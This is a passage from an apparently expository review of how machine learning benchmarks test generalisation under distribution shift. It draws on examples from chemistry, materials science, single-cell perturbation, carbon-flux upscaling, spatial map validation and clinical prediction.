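The artificial negative examples may explain more. Nobody has collected a systematic set of pairs that don't interact, so the dataset pairs each enzyme with three molecules similar to its real substrate and labels those pairs negative. These labels conflict with the usual assumption that similar molecules interact with similar partners, and some of the apparent errors could be real interactions that nobody has tested. A low AUC on new molecules may therefore partly reflect how the negatives were chosen, although the original split has the same problem.

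### The dataset defines the claim

Even with a good split, a score can be hard to interpret if nobody knows what the data represent. Nael and colleagues argue this about QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models, which predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. They describe several choices in preparing a dataset that change what a model learns.

Whether a molecule is new depends on how molecules are defined. Public databases may list the same drug in different salt forms or with its hydrogen atoms in different places. If a team counts these as separate molecules, the same drug can end up in both training and test data. Many papers name only the program used to "standardize" the structures, so readers can't tell what counts as a new molecule.

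A team also has to decide how to combine measurements. A database may contain tests of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein and tests of its effect on cells. Binding strength alone doesn't show whether a molecule activates the protein or blocks it. If the team merges both kinds of measurement into one label, "active", a good score doesn't show which kind of activity the model predicts, however the data are split.

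Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most to a chemist. Models that rely on similarity tend to fail on activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different activity. Nael and colleagues cite benchmarks in which many models failed on these pairs despite good overall scores.

They propose publishing a "data set contract" with every model. It would include code that rebuilds the dataset from the raw records, the rules for identifying molecules and merging measurements, and several splits, each labelled with the kind of generalisation it tests. It would also report how similar the training and test data are. They argue for this without testing it experimentally, but the enzyme results illustrate why the splits need labels, since an AUC of 0.95 for enzyme–substrate prediction is true of one of the five splits and badly misleading for the others.

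### Leaving out elements and crystal structures

Materials scientists commonly claim generalisation by leaving a chemical element out of the training data and predicting the properties of compounds that contain it. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested how hard such tasks are, using three databases of calculated properties: the Materials Project (146,000 entries), JARVIS (76,000) and OQMD (about a million). The models mostly predicted formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements.

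For each task, the team held out all materials with one characteristic and trained on the rest. The characteristic was a chemical element, any element from one period (row) or group (column) of the periodic table, or one of three levels of crystal symmetry. They kept every task with at least 200 test materials, which left more than 700 tasks. They tested five types of model, ranging from decision trees to a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

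Most tasks were easy. When one element was left out of the Materials Project training data, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, had an $R^2$ above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks, compared with 68% for XGBoost, a much simpler model that combines decision trees. When one space group (a type of crystal symmetry) was left out, ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 every time. Leaving out whole rows of the periodic table was harder, but ALIGNN still reached 0.95 to 0.97 on the fourth, fifth and sixth periods.

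The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine $R^2$ was negative, so the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. The models systematically overestimated the energy of hydrogen compounds, but ALIGNN's predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and 0.9 for oxygen. The predictions could therefore be useful for ranking compounds even though the energies were wrong.

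To explain the pattern, the team distinguished two meanings of out-of-distribution (OOD). Test data are statistically OOD if the distribution of some attribute differs from training, as it does in all 700 tasks. They are representationally OOD if they also lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation of materials. To find this region, the team used UMAP to map the representations to two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data there. They counted a test material as inside the region if the density at its position exceeded a threshold.

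| Held-out materials | Share inside the training region | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of the fifth period | 93% | Good |
| Five or more elements | 92% | Lower error than on ordinary test data |
| Magnesium | 76% | Much worse on the 24% outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | $R^2$ of 0.8 on the part inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | $R^2$ above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |

Li, Rubungo and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks test only interpolation, or prediction between known cases. They give these shares for individual tasks, not a count for all 700.

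Whether a held-out element is new to a model depends on how the model represents it, so the same split can be interpolation for one model and extrapolation for another. Most of the models receive properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place magnesium, for example, between elements in the training data. The language model receives the element's symbol. It did worst on most of the tasks with a held-out element, although it was good at ordinary prediction.

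The distinction also affects whether more data help. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew, but for hydrogen compounds in OQMD, it rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials. These results suggest that models succeed on materials with five or more elements because 92% of those materials lie within the region the training data cover. This explanation is simpler than the one in earlier work, which presented the success as an ability that emerges in large models.

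The map is a rough guide, because it compresses a complex description into two dimensions, and the density of the training data doesn't predict every error. The team also tuned each model's hyperparameters once on a random sample of the whole database, including materials from groups that were later held out. This breaks the strict rules of domain generalisation, although using the same hyperparameters for all tasks leaves little room to fit any particular group.

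Leaving out an element or a structure type is domain generalisation if the setting is defined by domains. Under Zhai's definition, which is based on which inputs can occur, most of these tasks are closer to subpopulation shift, because the models were trained on materials like the test cases.

### New inputs or new property values

People who search for materials often want one that outperforms all known ones, such as a harder alloy or a better insulator, so the novelty that matters is in the outcome $Y$. A compound with a completely new structure can have an ordinary melting point, and a slight variation on a known compound can have an extreme one.

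In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) cite the materials study and note that tests with new inputs often reduce to interpolation. They therefore hold out the 5% of materials or molecules with the highest values of a property. Models that did well on ordinary values rarely predicted anything beyond the range in the training data. Some methods cannot do so at all. A random forest averages outcomes from its training examples, so if the stiffest training material has a value of 200, the forest never predicts more than 200.

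In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) hold out both ends of each property's range by estimating how common each value is and reserving the molecules with the rarest ones. They reserve the rarest 10% for the eight properties from QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules, and the rarest 1,000 for density and heat of formation, which come from another collection of about 10,000 molecules. Of the 15 models tested, none did well on all ten properties, and the best had an average error three times as large on the rare values as on ordinary ones.

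Some models predicted rare values of density or heat capacity about as well as ordinary ones, but none did well on four properties that depend on how electrons are distributed in the molecule. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models' descriptions of molecules lack this information.

Pretraining on large collections of molecules gave similarly mixed results. It reduced the error on ordinary values by 31%, 35% and 12% for three chemical language models, but barely changed their error on rare values. In another experiment, a model was first trained on one property of all the QM9 molecules, including those later held out, and then on a second property. Performance on rare values improved when the two properties were strongly correlated and got worse when the correlation was weak (below 0.35). In the successful cases, the model had in effect seen approximate answers for the test molecules.

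Tuning hyperparameters directly on the rare values, a form of oracle selection, lowered the error on density by 60%, but the model still couldn't generalise far beyond the training range. Adding some real examples with extreme values worked better, improving results on seven of the eight QM9 properties. This again changes the setting, because the model now has labelled target data.

Segal and colleagues propose a method that learns to predict a material's property from a known reference material and the difference between the two. For the compound B₄ReU, the method selected BiHoPd as the reference. It had already been trained on the pair B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, which differ from these two compounds by one nearby element each (thorium instead of uranium, dysprosium instead of holmium). If similar differences in composition cause similar differences in a property, such analogies can lead to predictions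 beyond the known range.

On the highest values, the method had the lowest error for 10 of 12 properties of solids and all four properties of molecules. Finding the best candidates was harder. Precision, the share of chosen candidates that were correct, was measured on equal numbers of extreme and ordinary materials. Each ordinary material chosen by mistake counted 19 times, because ordinary values are 19 times as common in the full data. For bulk modulus (resistance to compression) in the Materials Project, the method's precision was 60%, compared with 22% for the best alternative. For three of the four molecular properties, its precision was between 6% and 16%, no better than that of the best alternative.

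Extrapolating to property values outside the source range doesn't fully match any of the three settings. Splitting one dataset by its outcome leaves $P(X|Y)$ unchanged, so it is a label shift in the strict sense, but reweighting can't help because the extreme outcomes have probability zero in the source. The task is closest to domain generalisation, with ranges of the property as domains. Unlike in domain generalisation, however, a researcher with a list of candidates already has all their inputs, but can't pick out the target group because membership depends on the unknown outcome. This makes the mixed test of Segal and colleagues more realistic than a test on extreme cases alone.

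### An unseen gene or an unseen cell type

In a genetic perturbation experiment, biologists switch off individual genes or turn up their activity, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes in each cell. There are too many combinations of genes and cell types to test them all, so researchers want models that predict the results. A test case for such a model can be "unseen" in several ways.

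| Test case | What the model has seen | Closest setting |
|---|---|---|
| New gene, known cell type | Perturbations of other genes in that cell type | Domain generalisation across perturbations |
| New pair of genes, each seen alone | Both single perturbations | New combination of seen parts |
| New pair, with one or both genes unseen | At most one of the single perturbations | Domain generalisation across perturbations |
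| Known perturbation, new cell type | The same perturbation in other cell types | Domain generalisation across cell types, or adaptation if the model trains on untreated cells of the new type |

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with very simple rules. Five were foundation models, pretrained on data from large numbers of cells. The first test used K562, a line of leukaemia cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62. The team did this for five random splits of the pairs.

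The simple rule adds up the two separate effects. With $y^{\varnothing}$ for the activity of all genes in untreated cells, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ for the activity after perturbing gene A or B, the prediction is

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 2 in untreated cells, 3 after perturbing A and 2.5 after perturbing B, the rule predicts 3.5 after perturbing both. All the deep learning models had substantially higher errors than this rule. The rule can't predict interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but none of the models identified interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

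In tests on three datasets with single genes that were absent from training, no deep learning model consistently beat the simple rule of predicting the average result of all the training perturbations. A linear model did better when it used perturbation data from a second cell line. It used data from RPE1, a retinal cell line, to help predict effects in K562, and vice versa. But the second cell line's data can include a perturbation of the gene held out in the first. The model then transfers a known effect between cell types instead of predicting the effect of a gene whose perturbation it has not seen.

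In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) held out 25% of the perturbations in each of ten datasets and repeated this three times. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and actual change from untreated cells. On this score, predicting the same average for every unseen gene beat three specialised models (CPA, GEARS and scGPT) on all ten datasets.

Perturbed cells have much in common, whichever gene was the target. In RPE1, for example, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of untreated cells, probably because chromosome damage stopped many of them from dividing. Some datasets also contain mainly genes with related functions. A model can therefore learn most of a held-out gene's effect from the other genes in the training data.

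Suppose perturbations change the activity of four genes by (+2, +2, −2, −2) on average, and a new perturbation changes it by (+3, +1, −2, −2). Predicting the average for the new perturbation gives a correlation of 0.94 with the true changes. But the new perturbation differs from the average by (+1, −1, 0, 0), and predicting the average amounts to predicting a difference of zero for every gene.

Viñas Torné and colleagues therefore measure changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated cell. All methods then scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. They also measured how strongly the perturbations in each dataset push cells in the same direction. With the usual score, this measure correlated with performance across the ten datasets at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. With the new reference, its correlation with average performance fell to 0.21.

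After fine-tuning, scGPT could partly predict which unseen perturbations make chromosomes unstable, with an AUC of 0.73. It was better than the average rule at predicting the effects of genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. Pretraining may have taught it which genes work together, so these genes may not be entirely new to the model even though they were held out.

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, made a broader comparison, with 13 models, 25 datasets and 24 measures. They tested unseen genes, unseen pairs and unseen cell types separately. For unseen genes, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most genes barely respond to a perturbation and a model that reproduces the untreated cell will score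 well. Most models failed on several datasets when the team tested whether they could predict which genes changed significantly. PerturbNet did best, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the genes it predicted and those that actually changed. The 2025 comparison did not include PerturbNet, so the finding that simple rules do best may not extend to every model and measure.

For pairs of genes, most models scored better the more of the two genes they had seen perturbed alone, and simple rules remained very competitive once the model had seen at least one. None of the six models tested on unseen cell types did well consistently. The difficulty of this task depends on how much the untreated cells differ between cell types, which is a change in $P(X)$, and on how differently the cells respond to the same perturbation, which is a conditional shift. The models usually did better when the untreated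 cells were similar. But they did badly on one set of drug experiments with similar cell types, probably because the drugs' effects varied so much. They did well on another dataset with very different cells, from several species, because the immune response was much the same in all of them.

Recent models do not remove this problem. *Dynamic graph prior-guided latent adaptation for generalizable single-cell perturbation response prediction* (Bie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a new model on drugs instead of genetic changes. It held out 10 cell types from a collection of 50 cancer cell lines, and tested them once with familiar drugs and once with new ones. With familiar drugs, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 8.7% higher than that of State, an earlier model. With new drugs, it was 79.1% higher than that of another model, CRISP. These percentages are relative to different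 models, so they do not show which task is easier. The new drugs were also only partly new to the model, which had access to data on the proteins many of them act on.

Bie and colleagues used untreated cells from the held-out types only as inputs at test time, not in training. A laboratory that wants predictions for a new cell type nearly always has such cells, so it could also train on them, using domain adaptation. Untreated cells would show how the new type differs before treatment, but not whether it responds differently to the drug. Li, You and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include similar and dissimilar cell types, each with both shared and divergent responses, so that researchers can tell whether a failure comes from differences between the cell types or between their responses.

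## Choosing the setting from the intended use

A new cell type calls for domain adaptation if the model's users will have untreated cells of that type before they need the predictions, and for domain generalisation if they won't. Five questions lead from an intended use to a setting. Their order matters because each answer limits the possible answers to the next.

1. What will people apply the model to? The answer should name the hospitals, years, regions or compounds, and say how much each one counts. For an air pollution map, "all of Germany" and "everyone who lives in Germany" are different targets. The first counts every square kilometre equally, and the second counts cities most.
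2. Did the training data include those groups? Researchers need to check each attribute separately, because a model may meet a familiar hospital in a new year. If they created the groups themselves, as with molecular scaffolds, they also need to look for close relatives of the target cases in the training data.
3. Will inputs or labels from the target arrive before the predictions are due? Satellite images already exist for countries without household surveys, but the records of next year's patients do not.
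4. Which errors matter? As explained earlier, the choice between average and worst-group error depends mainly on whether the mix of groups may change. With dozens of new domains, such as measuring sites, a tail error is often better. An example is the 90th percentile of the sites' errors, which only the worst tenth of sites exceed.
5. Can held-out domains stand in for the target? They can if they differ from the training domains in the same ways as the target does, and by about as much. If no available domain does, a few labels from the target are worth more than any way of splitting the existing data.

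The answers lead to a split, a rule for selecting the model and a measure.

| Intended use | Setting | Split | Selection rule | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups in the same proportions | None (in-distribution) | Random, keeping each patient or recording on one side | Best average on validation data with the same kind of split | Average error |
| Known groups, but the mix may change | Subpopulation shift | New cases from every group in the test set | Best worst-group score, or worst-class score without group labels | Worst-group error, or a weighted average if researchers know the new mix |
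| New groups with unlabelled inputs | Domain adaptation | Hold out whole domains but train on their inputs | Best score on another held-out domain after the same adaptation | Average error in the target |
| New groups with a few labels | Domain adaptation with labels | Hold out whole domains, then move a fixed number of labelled cases into training | Cross-validation on the few labels | Error on the remaining target cases, compared with a model trained only on the few labels |
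| New groups with no data | Domain generalisation | Hold out several whole domains | Best score on other held-out domains | Average over the domains, their spread and the tail |

Some uses, such as the hybrid settings described earlier, combine two rows.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test is misleadingly easy if it gives a model help that it won't have in use. Ploton and colleagues, for example, tested predictions of forest biomass with data on 11.8 million trees in about 60,000 map squares. With random test squares, the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they divided the squares into 44 regional clusters and predicted each from the others, the error was 77.5 tonnes, hardly better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

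As described earlier, the inputs revealed a square's location to within about 25 km, and the model mostly used them to infer that location. A standard check for spatial patterns in the model's errors found nothing wrong. Ploton and colleagues think that easy tests also explain why two well-known maps of tropical forest biomass, both with good validation scores, show opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

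An easy test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. As Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) explain in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, the final map usually comes from a model trained on all the data, so the validation method changes the map only through the settings and input variables it selects. If random test points lie next to training points, variables that merely identify a location score well and stay in the model.

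Tests that are too hard also lead to poor decisions. A hospital may reject a detector that would have worked well on its patients. A team that treats its task as domain generalisation may leave unlabelled target inputs unused. Choosing a model by worst-group error when the mix of groups is stable can raise the average error, as in the earlier example with a 95/5 mix.

### Carbon and water exchange where no tower stands

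Land ecosystems exchange carbon dioxide and water with the air. Towers with fast sensors measure these flows, called fluxes, but most towers are in North America and Europe. To estimate fluxes elsewhere, researchers train a model on data from the tower sites and apply it to weather and satellite data for the rest of the world, a task known as upscaling.

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark for upscaling, with hourly data from 207 sites between 2015 and 2022. A model predicts one of three fluxes from 13 inputs, such as air temperature, sunlight, vegetation type and satellite measures of greenness. The fluxes are evapotranspiration (the water lost by plants, soil and wet surfaces), carbon uptake by photosynthesis, and the net exchange of carbon dioxide. Each flux is a separate task with three test scenarios.

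| Scenario | Training data | Test data | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 2015–2018, at sites with at least five years of data | 2019–2022, at the same sites | Hybrid: known sites, new years |
| Spatial | 167 sites | 40 other sites, chosen at random | Domain generalisation |
| Temperature | The 167 cooler sites | The 40 sites with the highest average temperature | Domain generalisation to a warmer climate |

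Fries and colleagues measured how much $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ change in each scenario. For $P(X)$, they trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its accuracy was lowest in the temporal scenario, higher in the spatial scenario and highest in the temperature scenario, so the change in inputs grows in that order.

To measure the shift in $P(Y|X)$, they trained a model on part of the training data and measured its error on the rest. They then measured its error on the test data, weighted so that the test inputs resembled the training inputs. If the relation between inputs and flux were the same in the training and test data, the two errors should be about equal. The table gives the increase from the first error to the second.

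| Scenario | Evapotranspiration | Carbon uptake | Net carbon exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| Spatial | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| Temperature | 21% | 2% | 3% |

A larger change in inputs does not always come with a larger conditional shift. For evapotranspiration, the conditional shift was larger for later years at training sites than for new sites. The measure is rough because it covers only inputs that occur in both training and test data. A different weighting changed the increase for carbon uptake in the temperature scenario from 2% to 8%.

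Fries and colleagues then compared linear regression, XGBoost (already common in upscaling), a neural network with ordinary training, and the same network with CORAL, MMD or Group DRO. For each site (or each site and year in the temporal scenario), they calculated the typical error of hourly, weekly and seasonal values and of three other summaries. A method's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of its error to that of linear regression. For example, if CORAL's error is 6.4 and linear regression's is 8.1, CORAL's skill is 1 − 6.4/8.1 = 0.21. The table gives the average skill over all scenarios and summaries, first for the median site and then for the 90th percentile of site errors.

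| Method | Evapotranspiration, median | Evapotranspiration, worst tenth | Carbon uptake, worst tenth | Net exchange, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Group DRO | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| MMD | −0.35 | −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The methods differed most clearly in the worst tenth of sites. At the median site in the spatial scenario, the four best methods had hourly evapotranspiration errors between 4.7 and 5.0 hundredths of a millimetre per hour. In the temperature scenario, the 90th-percentile error was 8.4 for XGBoost and 10 for Group DRO. For weekly values in the same scenario, Group DRO's 90th-percentile error was 7.3, worse than the 6.6 from predicting the same value everywhere. Group DRO focuses on the worst training group, but this did not prevent large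 errors at the worst test sites.

Small differences in the table mean little because the worst tenth of 40 test sites is only four sites, too few to distinguish a skill of 0.17 from one of 0.16. MMD's failure is hard to interpret because it affected only evapotranspiration, and because Fries and colleagues tried only five strengths of its penalty and used a simpler version than the original method.

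The choice of summary also matters. In the spatial scenario, no method predicted year-to-year changes in evapotranspiration at the worst tenth of sites much better than a constant did. A model can therefore reproduce the seasons well but be of little use for studying how ecosystems respond to unusual years.

*Task Aware Modulation Using Representation Learning for Upsaling of Terrestrial Carbon Fluxes* (2026) gives more support to specialised methods. Its method separates what is particular to a location from what ecosystems have in common, and the study reports better results than tree-based models at new sites without tuning to any of them. The study uses a different collection of sites, so it does not show whether the method would beat XGBoost on FLUXtrapolation.

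The target is all the land without towers, which is absent from the training data. The inputs for that land are available, because upscaling uses only inputs that exist worldwide. The task that Fries and colleagues call domain generalisation therefore also permits domain adaptation. For example, a team could train with the Amazon's weather and satellite data before mapping the Amazon.

It is unclear how much adaptation would help. One option is importance weighting, but Fries and colleagues found the weights large and unstable when they considered them for one of their diagnostics. Soil properties and plants beneath the canopy also affect the fluxes, but global datasets cover them poorly or not at all, so the available inputs will not show whether they differ in the Amazon. A benchmark could test the value of adaptation by releasing the inputs of the held-out sites and comparing methods that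 use them with methods that do not.

On the fourth question, a global carbon total depends on the average error, while a regional map also depends on the tail of the error distribution. The fifth question has only a partial answer, because the 40 random sites resemble the other tower sites more than they resemble the Amazon, and even the 40 warmest sites are places where somebody chose to build a tower. Fries and colleagues describe their scenarios as stress tests rather than copies of the real task, and they propose testing the strongest methods on new towers as these join the network.

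Their default validation set for the temperature scenario could also be closer to the target. It is 20 sites drawn at random from the 167 cooler ones, so it favours models that do well at ordinary sites. Holding out the warmest of the 167 instead would imitate the step to a warmer climate. Users may choose their own validation set, and Fries and colleagues note that the benchmark in effect compares pairs of a model and a validation strategy.

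### The dispute over validating maps

Most map makers can't wait for new towers, so they estimate accuracy from the data they have. In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, ten folds, predict each fold with a model trained on the other nine, and combine the errors. Random cross-validation assigns points to folds at random. Spatial cross-validation keeps test points away from training points, either by holding out whole regions or by removing training data within some radius of each test point.

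Ploton and colleagues consider random cross-validation invalid for maps because nearby points are not independent. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km region in the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 sample points, trained a model on 28 inputs, estimated its error by several methods, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

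Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sample points were spread evenly or at random. When the points were clustered, it underestimated the error, because every test point had close neighbours in the training data while most of the map did not. The two spatial methods overestimated the error. The one that removed all training data within 350 km of a test point overestimated it severely in every design, because it tested only predictions far from the training data.

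Part of the dispute is about which error to estimate. Someone who wants to know the biomass of remote forests needs to know the error far from any data. Wadoux and colleagues instead estimated the average error over a whole region, much of which may lie close to a measured point. Roberts (2017) notes that holding out blocks can restrict the range of conditions in the training data, which overstates the error of predictions between measured points. Holding out blocks can improve the estimate if the model has to extrapolate.

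### Matching the test to the map

Newer methods are designed to make validation as hard as the mapping task. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, argue that cross-validation should create prediction situations like those involved in making the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, use distances to create such situations.

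1. Measure the distance from every map cell to its nearest training point, and from every training point to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Test whether the training points lie closer to each other than the map cells lie to them. If they do not, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into geographic clusters and merge the clusters into folds. Repeat this with many different numbers of clusters. A few large clusters put test points far from training points, and many small ones put them close.
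4. Keep the folds whose distances between test and training points best match the distances between the map and the training points.

The mismatch is the area between two curves:

$$W = \int \big|G_{\text{CV}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r)\big|\,dr$$

$G_{\text{CV}}(r)$ is the share of test points with a training point within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ is the same share for map cells. Suppose half of the map's cells lie 5 km from the nearest training point and half lie 45 km away, while random folds put every test point 5 km from its nearest training point. Then $W$ is 0.5 × 40 = 20 km. Folds that put half of the test points at 5 km and half at 35 km reduce $W$ to 5 km.

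In simulations with 100 training points on the Iberian Peninsula, the method gave fairly reliable estimates for all five sampling patterns. A larger $W$ was associated with a larger error in the estimated accuracy, and $W$ explained 60% to 73% of the variation in those errors. For 4,000 clustered points, the method took 1.2 minutes to assign the folds and train the models, compared with 4.8 days for an earlier version that tested one point at a time.

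Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that most maps lie between pure interpolation and pure extrapolation, so neither random nor spatial cross-validation suits them all. They repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling designs. Distance matching gave reliable error estimates in three, but underestimated the error in the fourth, where the map covered a region with no training points. The distances were about right, but the new region had conditions absent from the training data.

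Their remedy is to report accuracy only for the area of applicability, the part of the map where the inputs are no more unusual than those the model met in cross-validation. Inside this area, the estimates were closer to the true error. Random cross-validation produces a much smaller area than the other methods because its test points closely resemble the training points. Its high accuracy estimate may be correct, but only for that small area.

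Distance matching also needs data that span the prediction distances. Meyer and Pebesma point out that if all training points come from a single cluster, no choice of folds can imitate a prediction 1,000 km away. A few distant clusters make such distances available but provide little independent evidence about prediction error at those distances.

### Weighting the test errors

Validation and deployment can differ in environment as well as in distance. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) proposes target-weighted cross-validation, which corrects for both by changing how much each validation error counts.

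First, they create many test cases by holding out one point at a time and removing training data within a varying radius, so that the cases cover both short and long distances. They sort each case into classes, for example by distance to the nearest training point and by population density. They then calculate the share of map cells in each class and choose weights that give the test cases the same shares:

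$$\hat R = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i\,g(T_i) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u\in D} g(T_u), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $L_i$ is the error on test case $i$, $g(T_i)$ records its classes, and $D$ is the set of map cells. The weights match each variable's classes separately, so they are more stable than importance weights, which require an estimate of how common each combination of classes is.

One example is a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where concentrations vary more and are harder to predict. If the average squared error is 90 in those areas and 30 elsewhere, the unweighted average over stations is 60, which corresponds to a typical error of 7.7. The area-weighted average is 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 30 = 31.2, which corresponds to a typical error of 5.6, or 28% less.

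In the real data, the weighted error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than the others. Ordinary cross-validation therefore probably overestimated the error here, whereas it greatly underestimated it for remote forests in Africa. The lower estimate is right if every square kilometre matters equally. A health agency that wants to know how much pollution people breathe would weight the map by population, and the errors at the stations might then be closer to the right figure.

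The method assumes that the researchers know the target area, that the test cases cover every kind of map cell, and that the classes capture whatever makes some places harder to predict than others. If rural stations differ in some unrecorded way from rural places without stations, giving those stations extra weight will not correct the estimate.

The German data fit the second assumption poorly. The weights were so unequal that the estimate was only as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations, and there were no measurements at randomly chosen places to check it against. The evidence that the method works comes from simulations with known answers. Weighting by distance and environment was nearly unbiased there for random, clustered and environmentally skewed samples, as long as the test cases covered a range of distances. Distance matching removed the bias only for clustered samples.

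### The case for a probability sample

Wadoux and colleagues instead recommend collecting new test data with a probability sample, in which places are chosen at random and every map cell has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If each cell has the same chance, the average squared error in the sample equals the average over the whole map, apart from random variation. This holds however the errors are distributed in space, even if some test points lie next to training points. Researchers can also calculate a valid confidence interval, which cross-validation on convenience samples does not allow.

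In the Amazon experiment, random samples of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little. The advocates of matching and weighting do not dispute this. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer say that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate and that every form of cross-validation is a substitute for one. Probability samples are hard to collect in practice because a random point may lie in a swamp, on private land or several days' walk from a road. Meyer and Pebesma discuss several prominent global maps of soil, trees and soil animals, none of which relies on a probability sample.

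A single accuracy figure for a world map averages over continents, so it is little use to someone planning a reserve in one valley. A random sample from that region would be more useful. If researchers can collect only a small random sample, they can use matched or weighted cross-validation to develop the model and keep the sample for the final evaluation.

### Clinical prediction: a new hospital, a later year, 500 local labels

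The same questions apply to predictions about patients. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that build clinical prediction models on their own. It has 15 tasks from 10 datasets. In five of the tasks, the test patients come from a different study, hospital or period than the training patients, and the table shows four of them.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Setting |
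|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, new hospitals | 83,626 intensive-care stays | 11,133 stays at other hospitals | Domain generalisation |
| Death from breast cancer, later period | Diagnoses from 2010–2013 | Half of the patients diagnosed in 2014–2015 | Domain generalisation across years |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 20,336 patients at hospital A | 4,000 patients at hospital B | Domain generalisation |
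| Sepsis, 500 local labels | The same, plus 500 labelled patients at hospital B | The same 4,000 patients | Domain adaptation with labels |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model has to warn of it early. The next table gives scores from 0 (no better than an uninformative prediction) to 1 (perfect). The percentage in brackets compares each score with that of a model whose training data included the target population. The simple model used fixed settings, and Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, ran with a small language model.

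| Task | Simple model | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, new hospitals | 0.736 (99%) | 0.751 (100%) |
| Death from breast cancer, later period | 0.724 (99%) | 0.745 (103%) |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 0.199 (52%) | 0.231 (52%) |
| Sepsis, 500 local labels | 0.248 (65%) | 0.299 (67%) |

In the first two tasks, the percentages compare models on the same test patients, so the shift did little harm there. The sepsis percentages are harder to interpret because the comparison score comes from patients at both hospitals, while the new-hospital score comes only from hospital B. Some of the gap may arise because sepsis is harder to predict at hospital B.

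The effect of the 500 labels is clearer, because both sepsis tasks use the same test patients. The labels raised the simple model's score by 0.05 and Codex's by 0.07. The score of another agent, Autoresearch, fell from 0.268 to 0.253, which is within the variation between its runs. With only one new hospital, the benchmark can't show how much 500 labels would help elsewhere.

The relevant row depends on how the model will be used. A company that sells a sepsis alarm to hospitals it has never worked with needs the new-hospital task, ideally with many more hospitals. A single hospital that can review 500 of its own records needs the task with local labels. It should also train a model on those 500 records alone, to check whether the other hospital's data help. A cancer registry that wants to predict outcomes for future patients needs the later-period task.

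All the tasks supply the test patients' inputs while the agents build their models, and hide only the outcomes. This is realistic for a new hospital if it will share unlabelled records, which can then be used for domain adaptation. It is not realistic for the later period, because in 2013 nobody had records of patients diagnosed in 2014. A strict test of prediction for a later period would withhold the inputs until the model was final.

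Doctors often act on the size of a predicted risk, so a clinical model also needs good calibration. Codex and Autoresearch had higher average scores than the simple models, but their calibration errors were about three times as large (0.086 and 0.075 against 0.027). Two of the agents' models for predicting readmission of diabetic patients had almost the same AUC (0.670 and 0.671) but calibration errors of 0.006 and 0.154.

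Much of the poor calibration came from a few choices, such as submitting a patient's average rank as if it were a probability. This does not lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the patients. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of the diabetes task, the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, while the AUC stayed about the same (0.676 and 0.683). Any measure that matters in use should therefore be part of the selection rule, as well as the final report.

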